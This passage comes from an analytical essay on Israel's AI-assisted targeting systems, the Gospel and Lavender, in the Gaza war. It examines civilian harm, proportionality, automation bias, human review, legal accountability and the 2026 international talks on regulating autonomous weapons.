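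The timing suggests that Lavender was not the main reason for Levy's 61 percent, which covers the first three weeks of the war. The officers say the army approved wholesale use of Lavender's lists only about two weeks in. The Gospel could have contributed from the start, but half of the targets in the first five days were power targets, a category the army had used in Gaza since 2014, five years before it set up its AI-based target centre.

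The view that policy did the harm and software enlarged its reach fits this evidence better. In a simplified, invented example, the number of civilian deaths is the number of strikes multiplied by the number of civilians each strike kills:

| All figures invented | 1 civilian killed per strike | 20 civilians killed per strike |
|---|---|---|
| 10 strikes | 10 deaths | 200 deaths |
| 100 strikes | 100 deaths | 2,000 deaths |

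If software raises the number of strikes from 10 to 100 and a new policy raises the deaths per strike from one to 20, total deaths rise from 10 to 2,000. Neither change alone would raise the total above 200, so we can't meaningfully assign each a fixed share of the deaths.

More accurate identification would have made less difference. If ten of the 100 men were not operatives, the strikes on their homes would kill 210 civilians, including the ten men. The other 90 strikes would hit operatives and still kill 1,800 civilians. By emphasizing misidentification, Rosen therefore leaves out most of the harm in such strikes.

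Sylvia concluded that the IDF had used AI to expand and speed up its targeting, but blamed any failures "solely on human choices". A former commander of US forces, writing in War on the Rocks, also attributes the civilian toll to institutional choices about the use of force. This is a persuasive view of who is responsible, but the software still made a difference, because without automation the army could have applied the new policy to far fewer people.

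Software could also make an attack disproportionate by undercounting the people nearby. The NZ Herald reported that the IDF estimated how many civilians were present with tools that analysed drone footage and counted phones connecting to cell towers. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) warned that phone data could lead commanders to wrongly conclude that an area had few or no civilians, especially when people had no electricity to charge their phones. If ten civilians were in a house and half of their phones were dead, software that did not correct for this might count five people, which would be within the lower limit that B. described.

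Evidence on the quality of the estimates conflicts. Sylvia saw no reason to doubt them, given how much intelligence Israel has on Gaza. One of +972's sources said the army knew "exactly how much collateral damage there is in every home", but B. said that officers did not really count people in the first week because they could not tell who was at home. If the estimates were accurate, commanders expected the deaths and must justify them, but if the estimates were poor, they must explain why it was reasonable to rely on them.

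To separate the effects of policy and software, investigators would need to know, for each strike:

- whether software or an analyst first proposed the target
- which limit on civilian deaths applied
- how many deaths the IDF expected, and how many occurred
- which weapon it used

They could then compare strikes on targets the software found with strikes on similar targets that analysts found without it, under the same limit and with the same weapon. Similar death tolls per strike would point to policy as the cause, while a higher toll for the software's targets would suggest that it added errors. They could also examine the changes B. described. If deaths per strike fell when the limit dropped from 15 to five, while the software stayed the same, the limit was probably responsible. A jump in strikes on homes after the army approved Lavender's lists would help show how far the software extended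 the campaign. When Lewis wrote in March 2024, the IDF had not even released the number of its attacks that had harmed civilians.

### Numbers and the commander's judgment

Some scholars argue that software also changes how commanders weigh harm. Jessica Dorsey (2025) warns in *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting?* that relying too heavily on computational models may displace the contextual judgment that proportionality requires. The article appeared online on 13 January 2026 in the 2025 volume of the International Review of the Red Cross.

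One mechanism Dorsey describes is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number one sees. A commander who sees an estimate of 12 deaths and a limit of 15 may approve the strike because 12 is below 15, without asking what the target is worth. Dorsey traces the reliance on such numbers to the Vietnam War, when the US military scored its progress village by village, and says that AI reinforces this existing habit. Gunneflo and Noll (2023), in *Technologies of Decision Support and Proportionality in International Humanitarian Law*, suggest that AI decision support and proportionality fit together easily because both build on cost-benefit analysis.

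The concern is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. Dorsey's example of people losing skills through reliance on AI is about doctors who detect cancer, not commanders. The reported limits in Gaza were army policy rather than the output of an AI system. A low enough numerical limit can also protect civilians. A US general told a defence magazine that the limit for a low-level commander in the fight against Islamic State was typically zero, and that a strike expected to kill 15 civilians needed special permission.

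Software may be good at estimating how many people are in a building, which is a factual task. Deciding whether their deaths would be excessive is a value judgment, and Taylor Woodcock, whose work appears in the Asser Institute's *The influence of AI decision support systems on legal assessments* (2023), concluded that current systems cannot make that judgment.

Maathuis and Scharringa (2025) are more optimistic. In *Hybrid AI Model for Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations*, they combined machine learning with expert knowledge in a model that assesses proportionality, and reported better accuracy and clearer explanations than existing models offer. But the law provides no set of correct answers on proportionality, so a model's accuracy means its agreement with the people whose judgments it is tested against.

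## Human judgment and accountability: who decides, and who answers for mistakes?

The IDF's main assurance is that people, not software, decide whom to attack. Rosen replied in Just Security that the harm in Gaza was happening with humans "in the loop", meaning that a person must approve a system's output before anyone acts on it. Rosen wrote that without strong institutional safeguards, human review would not reduce the risks enough, and in wartime it could become perfunctory.

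### How approval becomes a formality

+972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* notes that rapid target generation creates a need for rapid authorisation. This puts pressure on whoever approves the targets, but the army seems, from the figures, to have had time for a longer check than the one its officers described.

At 20 seconds each, reviewing 37,000 names would take one person about 206 hours. Ten officers working eight-hour shifts could finish in less than three days. At ten minutes each, the review would take about 6,170 hours, or eight working days for 100 officers. These figures are illustrative, since the sources do not say that officers reviewed every marked name. Even ten minutes may be too short to establish whether someone is a fighter.

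Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for evidence against it. It can make human review useless even when there is time for it. If nine names in ten are right, an officer who approves every name will be right nine times in ten, and won't learn of the mistakes unless someone investigates after the strike. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) cites an officer who reportedly felt he added nothing beyond a rubber stamp.

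Writers more sympathetic to the IDF accept that this is a problem. In the Lieber Institute's *Beyond the Headlines* (2024), Tal Mimran, Gal Dahan and two co-authors stress that a commander must authorise every target and may disregard the Gospel's recommendations. They also concede that automation bias is hard to avoid in heavy fighting, and they want training to address it.

An officer who doesn't know why the software picked a name has little to check. This can happen because a machine-learning model may not produce a readable explanation for its output. Human Rights Watch also lists causes that a military controls, such as secrecy, poor documentation and lack of training. The IDF says that the Gospel shows analysts the information behind each recommendation, but that helps only if they read it. The officers who described 20-second checks were using a different system, Lavender.

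Human Rights Watch argues that a military cannot use time pressure it created to excuse skipping precautions. This is not explicit in treaty law, but the argument is persuasive for strikes on suspected junior militants in their homes, because the army chose the pace of those strikes.

### The review that should follow

Mimran and Dahan (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Battlefield*, reply that critics have mistaken an early step for the whole process. They call the reported 20-second check "alarming" if accurate, but say that Lavender is used only while gathering intelligence. An intelligence officer's suggestion then goes to a "target room", where legal and operational advisers, engineers and more senior intelligence officers examine and sometimes reject it. For the Gospel, they cite an IDF statement that operational, legal and intelligence authorities give separate approval.

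If that happened for each of Lavender's names, the 20-second check matters much less. But +972 reports that officers spent those 20 seconds before authorising a bombing, so a later review by a target room seems unlikely. Mimran and Dahan do not say how many of Lavender's names reached the target room in the first weeks of the war, how long the reviewers spent on each or how many they rejected. They also recommend that separate approval apply "without exceptions", which is a sensible rule but does not show that the army followed it.

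The number of reviewers matters less than whether they use different evidence. If a list of names contains ten mistakes and each of three reviews catches half of the mistakes that reach it, only one or two will remain. But if all three reviewers rely on the same summary and the same phone data, the second and third may catch nothing new, leaving five mistakes. A lawyer whose file describes a man as a Hamas operative can assess whether attacking such a man is lawful, but may have no way to know that the description is wrong.

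### Why Holland Michel does not blame the machine

Holland Michel's article in Just Security starts with a hypothetical case in which software labels a child with a stick as an adult with a gun, and soldiers kill the child. Holland Michel argues that the machine did not get it wrong, because a computer produces what its code and data lead it to produce unless it has been hacked or has malfunctioned. Militaries already accept that machines have no legal responsibility. Holland Michel reasons that if software cannot comply with the law by being right, it cannot break the law by being wrong, so the fault lies with people.

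It follows that a person must always be able to make the right decision whatever the software recommends. For that, the person has to understand three things about the output:

- **Uncertainties** are what the system cannot tell its user. An infrared image contains no colour, for example, and the training data may not have included any children with sticks.
- **Assumptions** turn data into a label. A system might mark any aircraft that approaches at more than 300 knots as a threat, although airliners also fly that fast. Regularly changing phone numbers may suggest militancy in one place, but civilians in Gaza often do so because they have lost a phone or their service.
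- **Biases** are systematic differences between the world the system was built for and the one where people use it. A system that treats everyone with a gun as a threat will wrongly flag farmers who protect their livestock.

Holland Michel thinks no system can be free of bias, so the best a military can do is use each system only where its biases matter less. That requires knowledge of the local population as well as the software, and Holland Michel says decades of research have not shown how people can reliably allow for these biases, let alone quickly and in combat.

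The argument rules out the machine as a culprit, but it does not follow that some person must be guilty. Software that marks a child as a gunman has failed at its task, in the same sense that a collapsed bridge has failed even though it obeyed the laws of physics. The law also allows for honest mistakes, so the child's death may not be a crime if the commander took every feasible precaution and reasonably believed that the target was a fighter.

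Holland Michel acknowledges much of this difficulty at the end of the article. An operator is not fully to blame for a flaw that nobody disclosed. The designers may have legal protection, or may never have seen the flaw in testing. The leaders who chose the system are unlikely to face a court martial. Each person has a partial excuse, which creates an "accountability gap".

The gap is narrower in the case the officers described. They said that the army had measured a 10 percent error rate before it approved wholesale use of Lavender's lists, so those who approved it could not claim they didn't know the risk. An officer who had 20 seconds to review a name knew that the list contained mistakes, but not whether that name was one of them. On those facts, the commanders who set the policy bear more of the responsibility than the officers who carried it out.

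### The engineers and the commanders

Klaudia Klonowska, who surveyed the expert commentary for the Lieber Institute in June 2024, found that it had largely neglected the people who build these systems. Engineers choose the model, select and label the training data, and judge whether the results are good enough. Klonowska's main example is deciding whose data to label "Hamas operative", which shapes every later recommendation. If the military updates the system during a war, engineers probably keep making such choices throughout.

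This correction is useful, particularly since one of +972's sources said Lavender's training data included people the source did not consider militants. But an engineer can measure an error rate without the authority to accept it. By the officers' account, the army decided that 90 percent accuracy was good enough. Mimran and Dahan oppose criminal liability for designers because the commander makes the final decision. Their position is reasonable when an engineer reports a system's limits honestly, but less so when the engineer conceals them.

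In *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, Scharf and Bazzy (2026), of Case Western Reserve University's law school, want courts to extend command responsibility to AI systems by treating them as "digital subordinates". Under that doctrine, commanders are criminally liable for subordinates' crimes that they knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish. Commanders would have to ensure that AI systems are properly designed and tested, monitor them in use, and intervene when necessary. Only people would be punished, and developers and procurement officers could also count as commanders.

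The "should have known" standard would discourage commanders from remaining ignorant of a system's flaws. But the doctrine depends on a crime by a subordinate, and software cannot commit one. Scharf and Bazzy themselves say that AI lacks agency and intent. A human analyst who wrongly approves a name may only have been careless, and most war crimes require intent or knowledge, so there may be no underlying crime for the commander to answer for. Programmers also don't normally have effective control over the soldiers who use their software, which the existing doctrine requires.

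Their second proposal relies on the International Criminal Court's 2014 conviction of Germain Katanga, a Congolese rebel leader, as an accessory to an attack on the village of Bogoro. Katanga did not commit the crimes himself but knowingly contributed to the group that did. Scharf and Bazzy would apply similar reasoning to people who knowingly deploy a dangerous targeting system. But the relevant rule requires a group with a common criminal purpose. Because software has no such purpose, prosecutors would have to find it among the people who used the system.

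Prosecutors could also argue from statistics. The court's statute defines knowledge to include awareness that a consequence "will occur in the ordinary course of events". If one name in ten is wrong and the errors are independent, the chance that 50 attacks include no wrong name is about half of one percent. A commander who knew the rate would know that some attacks would hit the wrong people. It is uncertain whether a court would accept this as knowledge of a crime, since any long campaign is almost certain to include mistakes. The case would be stronger if the commander had also rejected an easy way to reduce mistakes.

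Scharf and Bazzy's account of the war needs some caution. They attribute about 25,000 deaths to strikes on targets that AI identified, citing Rosen, but Rosen's figure was the total number of targets attacked. Their example of Ibrahim Biari, a senior Hamas commander, also supports their argument less well than they suggest. In late 2023, Israel used an experimental AI audio tool to estimate where Biari was, and the strike that killed him also killed more than 125 civilians. The military had reportedly received internal warnings that it would have to destroy several apartment buildings. If so, the software estimated a location, and people fairly clearly made the decision that matters, which was to accept the expected harm.

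AI also did not create the general lack of accountability. *Beyond the Headlines* describes accountability for battlefield mistakes as "virtually nonexistent" with or without advanced technology. Israel can be responsible as a state for an unlawful attack even if no individual is guilty of a crime, but establishing that responsibility also requires evidence about what happened.

### Rosen's twelve questions

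The table groups Rosen's twelve questions about the Israeli systems by purpose and gives the original numbers.

| Purpose | Questions | Answers so far |
|---|---|---|
| How the systems work | Which systems does Israel use, and how did it develop them (1)? Can officials explain the outputs (3)? Does Israel feed in US or allied intelligence (8)? | Partial. The IDF has described the Gospel and Lavender, and says the Gospel shows the basis for its suggestions. There is no known answer about allied intelligence. |
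| How people review targets | How many targets do the systems produce, and what share does the military approve (4)? How long does a check take (5)? Who reviews the targets, and at what rank (6)? | The IDF has described the sequence of approvals. There is no known official figure for the time per target or the approval rate in this war. |
| How often the systems err | What safeguards exist (2)? What is the error rate, and does it vary (7)? Does AI also estimate civilian harm, and if so, how new are those systems and what testing have they had (10)? | The IDF points to human approval as a safeguard. The 10 percent figure comes from anonymous officers. Press reports describe software that estimates civilian presence, but not its testing. |
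| Whether the military learns | Do the algorithms reflect past lessons about civilian harm (9)? Is there a review after mistakes (11)? What accountability mechanisms exist (12)? | A standing IDF body examines suspected violations. There is no known account of how it deals with the role of software. |

The official answers mostly describe procedures rather than giving the numbers needed to resolve the disputed points. Question 5 may be the easiest to settle. If the system records when an officer opens and approves a file, the IDF could publish typical review times without revealing any intelligence source. Klonowska noted in June 2024 that the IDF had not disclosed how long its reviews took.

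### The treaty gap and the talks of 2026

UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. It would normally cover machines that select and attack targets without human intervention. *Beyond the Headlines* is far less critical of the IDF than Rosen is, but it agrees with Rosen that the Gospel is not such a machine. It counts only two of the Israeli systems it discusses as autonomous weapons, the missile defence systems Iron Dome and David's Sling.

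A military could therefore stay outside the treaty by having a person approve every recommendation after a few seconds. Drafters could address this by requiring meaningful human control and defining it by the reviewer's time, information and authority. Rosen goes too far, though, in calling military AI "unregulated", because the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions apply to every attack that the Gospel or Lavender supports.

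In the September 2024 podcast, Just Security asked Rosen what governments could do without a global agreement. Rosen proposed regular legal reviews of military AI. Rosen also wanted governments to redact and declassify their policies on military AI, including its use by intelligence agencies, where much targeting work begins, and urged states to agree on how international law applies to specific uses, as lawyers had tried to do for cyberspace.

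Declassified policies would do most to answer the twelve questions. Legal reviews would need to be regular, as Rosen suggested, because a review of Lavender at one threshold reveals little about its use at a lower one. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to review new weapons, means and methods of warfare. Mimran and Dahan think systems such as the Gospel and Lavender should undergo these reviews. However, Israel has not joined the Protocol, and it is doubtful that customary law imposes the same duty.

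Rosen also said that Israel had endorsed none of the recent international declarations on military AI. About two thirds of the governments at the Seoul summit, including the United States but not China, endorsed its "blueprint for action", whose principles Rosen called "quite banal". Israel had also not joined a separate US-led declaration. None of these texts is binding, so signing them would not have changed Israel's legal duties, but it would have given allies a public commitment to cite.

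Guterres's 2026 deadline will probably pass without a treaty. In November, states met in Geneva to review the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the main forum for talks on autonomous weapons. Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report, lists Israel among the states that opposed a timetable for a binding agreement. According to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), a clear majority initially supported negotiating one by 2028, but the convention works by consensus and Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate". The states agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling whether it would be binding. Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026) reports that the talks will continue until 2028.

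Even a successful conference would probably have left Rosen's gap open. A separate UN process is more relevant to the Gospel and Lavender. States and other groups met in Geneva in June 2026, under a General Assembly resolution of December 2025, for informal exchanges on military AI more broadly. In its briefing for that meeting, Human Rights Watch called for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system "as the basis for targeting decisions". The IDF already says that Lavender's output can never be the sole basis for treating someone as a target, so Israel could argue that a moratorium in those terms did not apply to it.

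Other militaries now have similar reasons to resist one. Human Rights Watch cites reports that US forces used Palantir's Maven Smart System, combined with Anthropic's Claude model, to identify priority targets in the campaign against Iran that began in February 2026.
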